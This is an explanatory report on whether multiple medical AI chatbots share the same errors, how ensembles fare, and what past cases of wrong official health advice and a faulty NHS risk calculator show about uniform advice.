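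Some of these shared errors probably came from mistakes in the tests. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions. In one case the text of the answer options was garbled. Even if all 65 were faulty, every model still got the other 42 wrong.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions in text form. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, more than half the models chose one of these answers. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a dangerous answer.

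Two small studies of medical genetics differ on how much models' errors overlap. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, whenever two or more models missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer. For example, the models that didn't know which human chromosome is the smallest all answered 22, as the numbering suggests, but the correct answer is 21. This finding rests on only five questions. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar accuracy but partly different errors, with Claude and Gemini in particular tending to miss different questions. Each model missed between five and nine of 233 questions, which is too few to establish a pattern.

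Models may differ more when there is no single right answer. Chandak and colleagues also compared their 12 models' priorities with one another and found no evidence that these varied less than the 25 doctors' priorities. When a decision depends on the patient's values, consulting a second model could therefore show the patient that there is a choice to make. But most patients would not see this variety, because they consult only one model at a time.

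Nearly all of this evidence on errors comes from multiple-choice tests, which may exaggerate agreement. Models can all pick the same plausible wrong option, whereas models that have to write their own answers could be wrong in many different ways. Patients rarely give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from. But much medical advice is still a choice between a few options, such as going to hospital tonight or waiting for an appointment.

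### Measuring shared failure

Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how often several decision-makers all fail the same person. They call it *outcome homogenization*, and it is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent:

homogenization = (observed share of people whom every adviser fails) ÷ (product of the advisers' separate failure rates)

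Suppose 1,000 patients each consult two chatbots, and each chatbot gives wrong advice to 100 of them. If the errors were independent, about 10 patients would get wrong advice from both, since 10% of 10% is 1%. If 64 patients do, homogenization is 64 divided by 10, or 6.4. A value of 1 means the chatbots give wrong advice to the same people no more often than expected by chance.

Homogenization can be high even when few people are harmed. Suppose both chatbots improve until each is wrong for only 10 of the 1,000 patients, but the correlation between their errors stays the same. About six patients would then get wrong advice from both, 90% fewer than before. Homogenization would still rise from 6.4 to about 60, because independent errors would coincide for only 0.1 patients on average. The measure helps judge how much protection a second chatbot adds, but a health service would also need to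 know how many people are affected.

The result also depends on what counts as independent. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the data from both leaderboards. The earlier work had assumed that independent models would choose at random among the wrong options. When Jo and colleagues allowed for some questions being harder than others and some wrong options being more tempting, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

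Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Neither is wrong on the 800 easy ones, and each has an independent 50% chance of being wrong on each of the 200 hard ones. Each model's overall error rate is 10%, so a comparison that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be wrong on 10 questions. The actual number is about 50, five times as many, which gives a homogenization of 5. A comparison that allows for difficulty also predicts 50, which gives a homogenization of 1. Both calculations are correct, but only the first counts the overlap caused by question difficulty as homogenization.

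Adjusting for difficulty can also hide a real monoculture, because researchers usually judge how hard a question is by how many models get it wrong. If all the models learned the same false fact, the question would look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement among them. The excess agreement appeared when they added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models missed. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can account for any amount of agreement.

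The number of joint errors matters most to a patient deciding whether to trust two chatbots that agree. In the example, the second chatbot repeats half of the first one's mistakes, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to someone trying to reduce shared errors. A model with different training could help if the models have learned the same false fact, but if the question is hard for everyone, a different model or a doctor might do no better. These studies mostly compared models with one another, so they don't show whether a second doctor would have repeated fewer of the mistakes.

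### Does a majority vote help?

If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The improvement is smaller if they share some errors. If all three give the same wrong answer on 5% of questions and their other errors are independent, the vote is wrong 5.8% of the time, with each model still wrong 10% of the time overall.

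Real ensembles have usually done worse than this. Nananukul and Kejriwal tried every combination of their 12 models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in a similar test on legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Ensemble | Best single member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models, medical questions | 88.3% | 88.0% |
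| The six smaller of those models | 86.8% | 85.1% |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

In the medical study, a group of four models scored highest, at 89.4%, which was 1.1 percentage points above the best single model. Nananukul and Kejriwal picked this group after seeing the answers, so a group chosen in advance would probably gain less. The four-model group also cost about three times as much to run as the best single model.

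Weak members are one reason for these results, because several poor models can outvote a good one. In the law study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting cannot identify which one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes choosing each new model for the information it adds to the group, rather than for its accuracy alone. Tests on medical questions favoured more varied groups, drawn from different model families. No method of combining answers can help when every model is wrong.

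Wind and colleagues tested four ensembles of three models each. On average, the ensembles were slightly less accurate than their best members and made slightly more dangerous errors. All three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when they answered from memory. This suggests that a doctor who checked an answer with two other models would fairly often have found all three agreeing on a mistake.

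### When models share data or sources

Models can share errors because they learned from the same data. Bommasani and colleagues tested this by training groups of simple prediction models on either the same data or separate samples. Sharing the data reliably made the models fail the same people more often. Building models for different tasks from the same large, general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how much developers changed it. Adjusting the whole model for each task made the results less alike than leaving it fixed and training only a small final layer. By analogy, two medical chatbots built on the same company's model won't necessarily share all its mistakes, but they are more likely to if their developers changed little.

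Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) explain in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that training a model again on the same data helps only with some errors. Another training run may avoid a mistake caused by a random choice during training, but every run can fail on a rare group that is missing from the data. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual form of a disease. A random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of containing nobody with it. Ten models trained on a sample without any of these patients could all be accurate overall and still miss the disease in the same people. With a sample of 5,000 patients, the chance of including nobody with the disease falls to 0.7%, so collecting more data would help much more than training more models.

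A gap in medical knowledge affects every chatbot, however much text it learns from. If no journal has published a drug's effects in pregnant women, no company can train its model on them. False information can also spread to several models, as the invented disease bixonimania did.

Searching the same documents also makes models more alike. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, researchers gave a panel of models the same retrieved evidence for 169 questions. The models agreed with one another more, but the number of questions on which the majority was wrong rose from 16 to 20. That increase is small enough to be due to chance, but the result shows that greater agreement need not mean greater accuracy. When the three large models in one of Wind and colleagues' ensembles received passages from the same radiology website,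 the ensemble's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87.0%, but the share of questions on which all three made the same mistake also rose, from 7% to 9%.

When Wind and colleagues gave the models short explanations by clinicians who knew the correct answers, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. No ensemble improved accuracy by nearly as much. In practice, nobody can supply such explanations for every question, because the answer is not known in advance. But the result suggests that good shared evidence can improve advice far more than extra models can, and that mistakes in that evidence could affect every model that uses it.

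### When a second model is worth asking

A second model is most useful when it disagrees with the first. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, two models gave the same answer to 257 of 321 medical exam questions, and 244 of those answers were right. This accuracy was not significantly better than the stronger model's alone, so agreement added little reassurance. On the other 64 questions, at least one model had to be wrong, and a doctor using both would have known to look further. A majority vote that reports only the winning answer hides this warning, so an ensemble would be safer if it told the user when its models disagreed.

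Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest saving money by consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. But models often give consistent answers even when they are dangerously wrong. Wind and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how stable the answer was. Without outside evidence, average confidence was 95 for correct answers and 88 for dangerous errors. A system that relied on the first model's uncertainty would therefore miss many of the most serious mistakes. It would be better to choose which answers to check by how much harm they could do if wrong, which would include any advice not to seek urgent care.

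Even models with completely different training can all fail if they receive the same incomplete question. Many people in Bean and colleagues' trial left out important symptoms, and if someone pastes such a message into three chatbots, none of them learns about the missing symptoms. A doctor's examination or a blood test provides information that none of the models had. For a serious symptom, either is likely to add more protection than sending the same message to another model.

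If everyone used the same ensemble, they would still all be exposed to the same errors, and those errors would be harder to notice. In the example of three models that share half their errors, the vote is wrong on 5.8% of questions, and all three models agree on the wrong answer on 5% of questions, so most of the ensemble's mistakes would come without any disagreement to warn the user. A wrong official guideline could have the same effect, because models from different companies may all follow it. Test writers often take their correct answers from guidelines too, so a developer who chose the models with the highest scores could end up choosing the ones that repeat the guideline's mistake most consistently.

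## What happened when official health advice was wrong?

Doctors, governments and best-selling books gave whole populations the same health advice long before AI models did, and some of it was wrong for decades. Four well-documented cases are the advice on how babies should sleep, when they should first eat peanuts, whether to give patients a heart drug before surgery, and whether women should take hormones after menopause.

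### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the death of a baby under a year old for which investigators can find no cause. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) describes an early warning about sleeping position. In 1944 a New York pathologist named Abramson reported that two-thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were face down, although babies at the time usually slept in other positions. His report led to a short-lived campaign against front sleeping. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces and found that their oxygen fell under a rubber sheet but not under blankets. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty.

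Gilbert and colleagues then examined 83 books and pamphlets on baby care available to British parents between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all of them favoured putting babies to sleep on their back or side. From 1954 to 1988, many recommended the front. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and the front in the 1956 edition. He later argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head. Nobody had tested whether front sleeping was safer. Spock's book sold about 50 million copies, according to *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*.

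The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts was never unanimous, but it had a large effect. In one London study, 11% of healthy babies usually slept on their fronts between 1958 and 1961. The share was 58% in the English county of Avon between 1987 and 1989, and 72% in a US study from the late 1970s.

By 1970, two studies had compared the sleeping positions of babies who died with those of living babies. Gilbert and colleagues later combined them and found that the odds of sudden infant death syndrome were 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. The margin of error was wide, from 1.15 to 7.5 times, but even the low end meant higher odds for babies who slept on their fronts. Nobody combined the two studies at the time, and no new study of sleeping position appeared until 1986, although several researchers had collected the data for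 one before then.

The advice itself also made the harm harder to see. Families who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk for other reasons, such as higher incomes. Suppose front sleeping triples a baby's risk, but the babies of families who ignore the advice and use the back position are already at three times the usual risk. Both groups would then have the same death rate, and comparing them would not reveal the harm. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. In studies done before the advice changed, front sleeping raised the odds of SIDS about threefold. In later studies, when the families who followed advice were using the back position, it raised them about sevenfold. Some of the difference may also come from bereaved parents misreporting a position they had since learned was dangerous.

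In 1985 the paediatrician D. P. Davies reported in *The Lancet* that cot death (SIDS) was rare in Hong Kong, where babies usually slept on their backs. By 1991, researchers in nine countries and territories had linked front sleeping to SIDS, according to *Sleeping Position* (2026) by the Lullaby Trust, a British charity.

Avon's results appeared in July 1990, and the British government began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. Parents quickly changed how they put their babies to sleep. After local publicity in Avon, 28% of healthy babies in a small study there slept on their fronts, and in 1993 to 1995 the figure was 3% in three English regions. The American Academy of Pediatrics first advised against front sleeping in 1992, according to *Implementation of Safe Sleep Practice Recommendations for Infants in Inpatient Wards*. Finland never ran a national campaign, partly because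 SIDS was already uncommon there, and its clinics still often recommended side sleeping in the early 2000s, according to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*.

Gilbert and colleagues estimated the harm in England and Wales by assuming that without the wrong advice, the SIDS rate after the first month of life would always have been 0.6 per 1,000 births, as it was in the year after the campaign. On that assumption, there were 11,000 extra deaths from 1974 to 1991, or almost 12 a week. They estimated at least 50,000 extra deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia.

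They call the first figure crude. It attributes the whole fall to sleeping position, but the British campaign also warned parents about smoking and overheating. The *Clinical Evidence Handbook* notes that deaths in some countries had begun to fall before the campaigns. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out everyone who died before 1974. The exact number is uncertain, but such a rapid fall in so many countries is hard to explain unless front sleeping had caused a large share of the deaths.

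### Keeping peanuts away from infants

From the late 1970s, doctors encouraged parents to delay foods that often cause allergies, as *Parental Motivation for Introducing Babies' First Foods and Common Food Allergens* describes. The theory was that babies might become allergic to foods introduced too early. In 1998 the British government advised families with a history of allergy to keep peanuts from their children until the age of three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk children in 2000. Neither organization had a trial showing that avoiding peanuts prevented peanut allergy, and food allergies became more common while doctors gave this advice.

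Israeli parents often gave their babies a peanut snack called Bamba. *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence of peanut allergy* (Du Toit, Katz and colleagues, 2008) compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel, whose similar ancestry made a genetic explanation less likely. Peanut allergy affected 1.85% of the children in Britain and 0.17% of those in Israel. Babies in Israel aged 8 to 14 months typically ate about 7 grams of peanut protein a month, while those in Britain typically ate none.

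The two countries also differ in climate, diet and much else, so the comparison could not prove that eating peanuts prevented the allergy. The same research group tested this in a randomized trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP), published in 2015. The group enrolled 640 babies with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and assigned each baby to eat peanuts regularly or avoid them. At the age of five, 17.2% of the children assigned to avoid peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3.2% of those assigned to eat them. About one in seven high-risk babies who followed the old advice developed an allergy that eating peanuts early would have prevented.

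All the babies in LEAP were at high risk. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* acknowledges that the evidence for other children is weaker. A second trial, Enquiring About Tolerance (EAT), recruited babies from the general population but found a clear benefit only among families who followed the feeding plan. Those families may have differed from the ones who gave up.

By 2008, the academy had dropped its advice to delay peanuts because observational studies had found no benefit. But US guidelines didn't recommend early peanuts for high-risk babies until 2017, so many parents spent years without clear advice in either direction. Even in 2026, gaps in doctors' knowledge, mixed messages and parents' fears kept early introduction from being routine in primary care, according to *Decision Support Tools Strengthen Early Peanut Introduction Practices and Streamline Data Automation*.

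Allergy rates have nevertheless fallen. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* describes a 2025 study of US medical records in which 0.79% of young children were diagnosed with peanut allergy before the new guidance, 0.53% after the first version and 0.45% after the 2017 update. If the full drop applied to the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year, there would be about 12,000 fewer allergic children per year. This is only a rough guide to the harm the old advice did, because other changes between the periods could have contributed to the drop, and the first period began after the academy had withdrawn its advice. Peanut allergy was also rising before 1998, so the official recommendations cannot explain all of the rise.

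The new advice may also have a drawback. *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions* reports that infants have made more emergency visits for allergic reactions to food since the guidelines changed. Babies who eat allergenic foods sooner will have any first reaction sooner, so visits at that age could rise even if fewer children develop allergies overall.

### Beta-blockers before surgery

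Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Since surgery puts the heart under stress, doctors hoped that starting the drugs shortly before an operation would prevent heart attacks. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, a trial of only 112 patients that it had stopped early because the drug seemed to work so well. Among patients who didn't take the drug, 34% had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 3.4% of those who took it.

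US health bodies soon treated use of the drugs as a sign of good care. The National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of hospital performance, put them on its list of 30 safe practices, according to *Quantity Over Quality*. The European Society of Cardiology recommended them in 2009 for many patients at risk. Hawkes (2013) reported in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* that Poldermans chaired the committee that wrote this guideline.

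By then a much larger trial, POISE, had found that the treatment could be fatal. *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)* (Devereaux, Yang and colleagues, 2008) reports on 8,351 patients in 23 countries who were assigned to a beta-blocker or a placebo. Heart attacks affected 4.2% of patients on the drug and 5.7% of those on the placebo, but 3.1% of patients on the drug died within 30 days, compared with 2.3% on the placebo. The drug also caused five strokes for every 1,000 patients. Healio (2018) reported 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients after a year.

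A surgeon would have had little chance of noticing this. If 100 of their patients took the drug each year, fewer than one extra patient would die, and the surgeon would see fewer heart attacks.

Some cardiologists replied that POISE had used too high a dose and started it too close to the operation. The POISE investigators accepted that another regimen might give different results. But much of the evidence for a gentler regimen came from the DECREASE trials, which soon lost credibility. Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam dismissed Poldermans in 2011 for scientific misconduct. Its inquiry concluded that the data in one DECREASE study were fictitious and that records needed to check several others were missing. Poldermans said that the errors were unintentional. The inquiry did not examine DECREASE I because the trial was too old to fall within the inquiry's scope.

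Estimates of the deaths caused by the guideline differ widely. In 2013 Darrel Francis and colleagues at Imperial College London combined nine trials, excluding the DECREASE studies, and found that starting a beta-blocker raised the risk of death by 27%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 60%. Most of the data came from POISE. Britain had about 47,000 deaths a year within 30 days of operations of intermediate or higher risk. If everyone had received the drug, it would have caused 21% of those deaths (0.27 ÷ 1.27), which gives the 10,000 a year in Hawkes's headline. Francis told a reporter for a blog of the medical journal NEJM that nobody could reliably assess the damage.

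In January 2014 Francis and Graham Cole applied the same method to Europe. They multiplied 40 million operations a year by a death rate of 1.9% and then by 21%, which comes to about 800,000 deaths over five years. The *European Heart Journal* removed their article within 48 hours. Its editor said a colleague had mistakenly published it without peer review, according to Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014). A Retraction Watch reader objected that Francis and Cole had assumed every operation was as dangerous as those in the trials.

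A larger problem is that most patients never started the drug. *Beta-blocking agents in cardiovascular disease; are they here to stay?* raises this objection to the British estimate and calls the real number "probably much smaller". In Ontario, among patients aged 66 and over, new prescriptions before major planned operations peaked in early 2005 at 63 per 1,000. Among patients of a large US insurer, they peaked at about 23 per 1,000. These counts may miss drugs that hospitals started on the day of surgery. If 5% of patients had started a beta-blocker because of the advice, the same calculation would give about 600 deaths a year in Britain and 50,000 in Europe over five years. Both figures depend on the 27% being right and applying to every kind of operation.

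Practice did not follow the evidence closely. Prescriptions in Ontario had already fallen a long way before POISE was published, and its publication had no detectable effect on them. Prescriptions at the US insurer fell after publication, to 14 per 1,000 by the end of 2012. The European society replaced its guideline in August 2014, six years after POISE. US guidance now advises against starting the drugs immediately before surgery but recommends continuing them in patients who already take them, according to *Perioperative Management of Anesthesia in Patients With Cardiovascular Disease*.

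### Hormone therapy after menopause

Hormone therapy replaces oestrogen lost at menopause and usually includes a second hormone to protect the lining of the womb. It relieves hot flashes and strengthens bones. By the 1990s, many doctors also prescribed it to prevent heart disease, because women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks than women who did not. In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised all women to consider preventive hormone therapy after menopause. *National Use of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford, 2004) estimated that about 15 million American women were taking hormones in 1999.

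The women who took hormones also tended to be richer and healthier than those who did not, the same bias that hid the danger of front sleeping. The Women's Health Initiative avoided this bias by randomly assigning 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo. In 2002 its investigators stopped the trial early. For every 10,000 women taking hormones for a year, there were seven more cases of coronary heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more breast cancers, along with five fewer hip fractures. Doctors had expected hormones to reduce heart disease.

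The news changed practice quickly. Hersh and colleagues found that hormone prescriptions fell from about 90 million a year to an annual rate of 57 million by July 2003. According to CancerNetwork, in January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed the labels of all such products, whether they contained oestrogen alone or both hormones, to include boxed warnings, the agency's most prominent kind.

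In *Economic Return From the Women's Health Initiative Estrogen Plus Progestin Clinical Trial*, Roth, Etzioni and colleagues (2014) used a computer model to compare the next ten years with what would have happened if women had kept using combined hormones at the old rate. They estimated that the fall in use prevented 126,000 breast cancers and 76,000 cases of cardiovascular disease in the United States, but led to 263,000 more fractures. These figures suggest how much harm the earlier advice was doing, although they depend on assumptions about who would have taken hormones and for how long.

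Critics argue that doctors then overcorrected. Most of the women in the trial were well past menopause, with an average age in the sixties. In *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* (Sarnak, 2026), Wen Shen, a gynaecologist at Johns Hopkins University, says the results do not translate well to a woman of about 50. The trial also tested only one combination of pills, while many women now use patches or other hormones. In a companion trial of women whose wombs had been removed, oestrogen alone raised the risk of stroke but not of heart disease or breast cancer.

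*The Mortality Toll of Estrogen Avoidance* (Sarrel, Njike and colleagues, 2013) estimated that between 18,601 and 91,610 American women without a womb died early from 2002 to 2011 because they avoided oestrogen. It multiplied the difference in deaths among women in their fifties in the oestrogen-alone trial by the number of women who had stopped or never started taking it. This is weak evidence, because few women of that age died in the trial, so chance could account for much of the difference. Over 18 years of follow-up of all 27,347 women in the two trials, 27.1% of those assigned to hormones died, compared with 27.6% of those assigned to a placebo. Results were better for women who had started in their fifties than for those who had started in their seventies. The argument that the advice overcorrected is therefore strongest on symptoms, since many younger women went without an effective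 treatment for them because of risks that were small at their age.

In November 2025 the FDA asked companies to remove statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning. It approved the first six new labels in February 2026. The agency noted that only about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a hormone prescription in 2020, out of about 41 million in roughly that age group. It approved new labels for three more oestrogen patches on 30 October 2026, EconoTimes reported in *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on the labels. Products that contain only oestrogen and act throughout the body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining, according to The Medical Letter, a publication that reviews drugs for doctors. The FDA also recommended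 that labels suggest starting such treatment before 60 or within ten years of menopause, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

Use was already rising. At Johns Hopkins, prescriptions stayed between 18 and 28 per 1,000 patients until the end of 2024 but reached 61 in early 2026, according to Sarnak. By September, women across the United States were having trouble finding oestrogen patches, according to CBS News' *Estrogen patch shortage prompts doctors, lawmakers to seek FDA action*. Many people had sought the same medicine at once, as with hydroxychloroquine in 2020, but this time there was good evidence that it worked for them.

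The FDA says randomized studies show fewer deaths among women who start hormones within ten years of menopause. The Medical Letter is more cautious and says long-term safety data on the products younger women commonly use would be welcome. The new labels fit the evidence on age better than the old ones, but women and their doctors could overestimate the benefits, as they did in the 1990s.

### What exposed each error

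| Advice | When it was common | What exposed the error | Estimated harm | How long change took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put babies to sleep on their fronts | Mid-1950s to about 1990 | Comparisons between babies and between countries | About 11,000 deaths in England and Wales, 1974–1991 | 21 years from the first good evidence to the British campaign, then about two to four years |
| Keep peanuts from infants | Late 1970s to 2008 | Comparison of Britain and Israel, then a randomized trial | No reliable total | 9 years from the comparison to new US guidelines, with uptake still incomplete |
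| Start beta-blockers before surgery | About 1999 to 2014 | A randomized trial, then a misconduct inquiry | Up to 10,000 deaths a year in Britain, but probably far fewer | 6 years from POISE to a new European guideline |
| Take hormones to prevent heart disease | 1990s to 2002 | A randomized trial | About 200,000 cancers and cardiovascular cases in the US over ten years, if use had continued | About a year for prescriptions to fall by a third, then 23 years before the FDA narrowed the warnings |

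Differences between families and countries were enough to show that front sleeping was dangerous for babies. Researchers have never run a randomized trial of sleeping position and SIDS, and given the present evidence, it would be unethical to run one. The difference between Britain and Israel suggested that the advice on peanuts was wrong, but officials reversed it only after a trial. Doctors also differed in how they used beta-blockers and hormones, but those differences did not reveal the harm. For hormones, comparisons between users and non-users wrongly suggested a benefit.

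The size of the effect explains much of this. Front sleeping at least tripled the odds of death, and peanut allergy was 11 times as common in Britain as in Israel. Other differences between people are unlikely to produce gaps that large. Beta-blockers raised the risk of death by about a third in POISE, and combined hormones raised the risk of heart disease and breast cancer by a little over a quarter. Ordinary differences between patients can easily hide or mimic effects that small.

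A small relative effect can still do great harm if the outcome is common. The estimate for front sleeping is about one extra death per 1,000 babies born, while POISE found eight extra deaths per 1,000 patients treated. A deadly error in advice can therefore be almost impossible to notice without a trial. Uniform advice might make such errors harder to find, but even the varied practice of the 1990s did not expose these two.

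### How often is established practice wrong?

These four cases are well known because the advice failed, so they cannot show how often official advice fails. Counts of medical reversals, in which better evidence shows that an established practice does not help or does harm, give a better, though imperfect, estimate.

For *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. They found 363 that tested an established practice. The results contradicted the practice in 146 cases (40%), supported it in 138 (38%) and were inconclusive in the rest. The share of all medical practices that are wrong is probably lower than 40%, because researchers rarely spend millions testing a practice that nobody doubts, and leading journals tend to publish surprising results.

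Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) later found 396 reversals among just over 3,000 randomized trials in three leading journals, or about 13%. That figure is lower largely because many of the trials tested new treatments, which had no established practice to overturn, so it isn't evidence that medicine had become more reliable.

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) used a more relevant denominator, the 619 recommendations that two American heart associations had placed in their strongest category. In the next edition of each guideline, 80% of these remained, 9% were weaker or reversed, and 11% had disappeared. The missing ones weren't necessarily wrong, since a committee may drop a recommendation because it is out of date or too obvious to include, so perhaps 10% of the total turned out to be doubtful. Remaining in the next edition doesn't prove that a recommendation is right,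 since the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts would have passed this test for more than 30 years.

None of these studies weights errors by how many patients they affected, so reversed advice about a rare operation counts as much as reversed advice about how all babies should sleep.

### When uniform advice was right

The back-sleeping campaigns are the best example of what uniform advice can achieve. Gilbert and colleagues report that SIDS fell by 50–70% in many countries as parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts. In the United States, the rate fell from 1.3 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 0.6 in 2002, or about 2,800 fewer deaths a year among 4 million births. Some of that fall occurred because coroners began to record as suffocation certain deaths they would once have called SIDS. But Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024) report in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*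 that sleep-related deaths as a whole also dropped sharply in the late 1990s.

The advice to put babies to sleep on their backs works well as a single message because it is right for nearly every healthy baby, costs nothing and takes a few words to explain. It would save more lives if all parents followed it. Ding and colleagues note that about one-fifth of American mothers still place their babies in another position.

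If 11% of healthy babies slept on their fronts around 1960, 58% in the late 1980s and 3% in the mid-1990s, most of the campaign's effect was to reverse the increase that the books' advice had caused. Counting all the lives saved as a benefit of uniform advice, without subtracting the lives lost to the earlier advice, would overstate that benefit.

Advice about aspirin does not have this complication. Parents had given children aspirin for generations when, in the early 1980s, US health authorities warned them not to give it to children with flu or chickenpox. Studies had linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. Belay, Bresee and colleagues (1999) found in *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* that reported cases fell from a peak of 555 a year to no more than 36 a year from 1987. The benefit came from giving the warning to all parents.

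### How AI advice differs from a guideline

A guideline has a date, named authors and a list of sources, which helped outsiders find and measure the errors. Gilbert and colleagues could read what books had told parents 60 years earlier, and the Imperial College group could remove the DECREASE trials from the evidence and recalculate the result. AI advice leaves no comparable public record. In the sodium bromide case, the patient's doctors could not retrieve the conversation. A company can also change a model or its hidden instructions without telling anyone, so a researcher who finds an error may be unable to tell when it began or how many people received it.

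AI models also learn from guidelines and from the books and articles that repeat them. A chatbot that followed European guidance in 2010 would have recommended beta-blockers before many operations. Old advice remains in training data even after experts withdraw it. A model whose training ended before November 2025 might still describe the old boxed warning on hormones unless it looked up the current label.

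The other large difference is how fast advice spreads. Guidelines spread slowly and incompletely, which limited the harm from beta-blockers because most surgical patients never started them. A change to an AI model reaches all its users at once, so there is no long period in which only a few early adopters are exposed. Not all users will act on the changed advice, just as the Kenyan clinicians fully followed only a fifth of their tool's most serious warnings.

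Slow adoption also makes errors last longer. Suppose a wrong guideline gains followers steadily over ten years until half of all patients follow it, keeps them for ten more years, and then loses them over five. The average patient spends 8.75 years following the wrong advice. If everyone followed the same wrong advice from an AI model, the error would have to last 8.75 years to cause as much exposure. If the company corrected the model after six months, the average would be half a year. An AI model can therefore do less harm than a guideline despite its greater reach, if someone finds the error quickly.

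In the four episodes, finding the error and accepting the evidence usually took longer than spreading the correction. British parents largely abandoned front sleeping within a few years of hearing that it was dangerous, but that warning came 21 years after the evidence first pointed to the danger. Instant updates would have sped up only the spread of the correction. Gilbert and colleagues believe that a systematic review in the early 1970s would have revealed the danger at least 15 years sooner. AI tools could make such reviews much cheaper and repeat them whenever a new study appeared, but they could not have supplied the missing trials of beta-blockers or hormones.

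The hormone warnings gave the same prominent message to a woman of 50 with severe hot flashes and a woman of 70 with none. An AI model could also avoid this fault by asking about age, symptoms and medical history before it answers. Its advice would then be less uniform but more accurate, as long as the trials had included enough women like the one asking.

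## What happened when one piece of health software was wrong?

Health software was spreading errors long before chatbots. Three well-documented cases are a heart-risk calculator in English general practices, the system that invites women in England to breast screening, and an American algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The evidence about AI tools is newer, and most of it shows that a tool gives wrong answers in a test. Establishing that wrong advice reached many people takes more evidence, and measuring how many of them it injured takes more still.

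### A heart-risk calculator in England

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors in England used it to decide which patients to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The threshold was a 20% risk until 2014 and 10% after that. Many practices ran QRISK2 inside SystmOne, a patient record system made by TPP that could fill in the calculator's inputs from a patient's record.

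In April 2016 TPP discovered that these automatic scores could be wrong. The calculator and the record system used different sets of medical codes. Some codes were missing from the calculator and others were matched incorrectly, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). If the calculator didn't recognise the code for a family history of heart disease, for example, it would calculate the risk as if the patient had no such history. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got correct scores, as David Geddes of NHS England explained in *In full*, a letter to practices.

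The fault went back as far as 2009 and affected between 260,000 and 270,000 patients in 2,600 practices. Doctors had little chance of noticing it, because each practice had only about 100 affected patients over seven years and most of their scores were only slightly wrong. A risk of 9% looks as plausible as one of 11%, even though the treatment threshold lies between them. Some scores were too high and others too low. A shared software fault can affect patients differently depending on what is in their records.

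Management in Practice reported that TPP told the authorities and that the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, wrote to practices on 11 May. By 9 June TPP had fixed the calculator, and the MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to patients to be low. TPP gave practices lists of patients to review. The first priority was people who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

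The corrected scores could not show how much harm the fault had done. They used each patient's latest details, so a higher score might only mean that the patient had aged. Statins had lowered the cholesterol of patients already taking them, so doctors could not tell what those patients' risk would have been without the drug.

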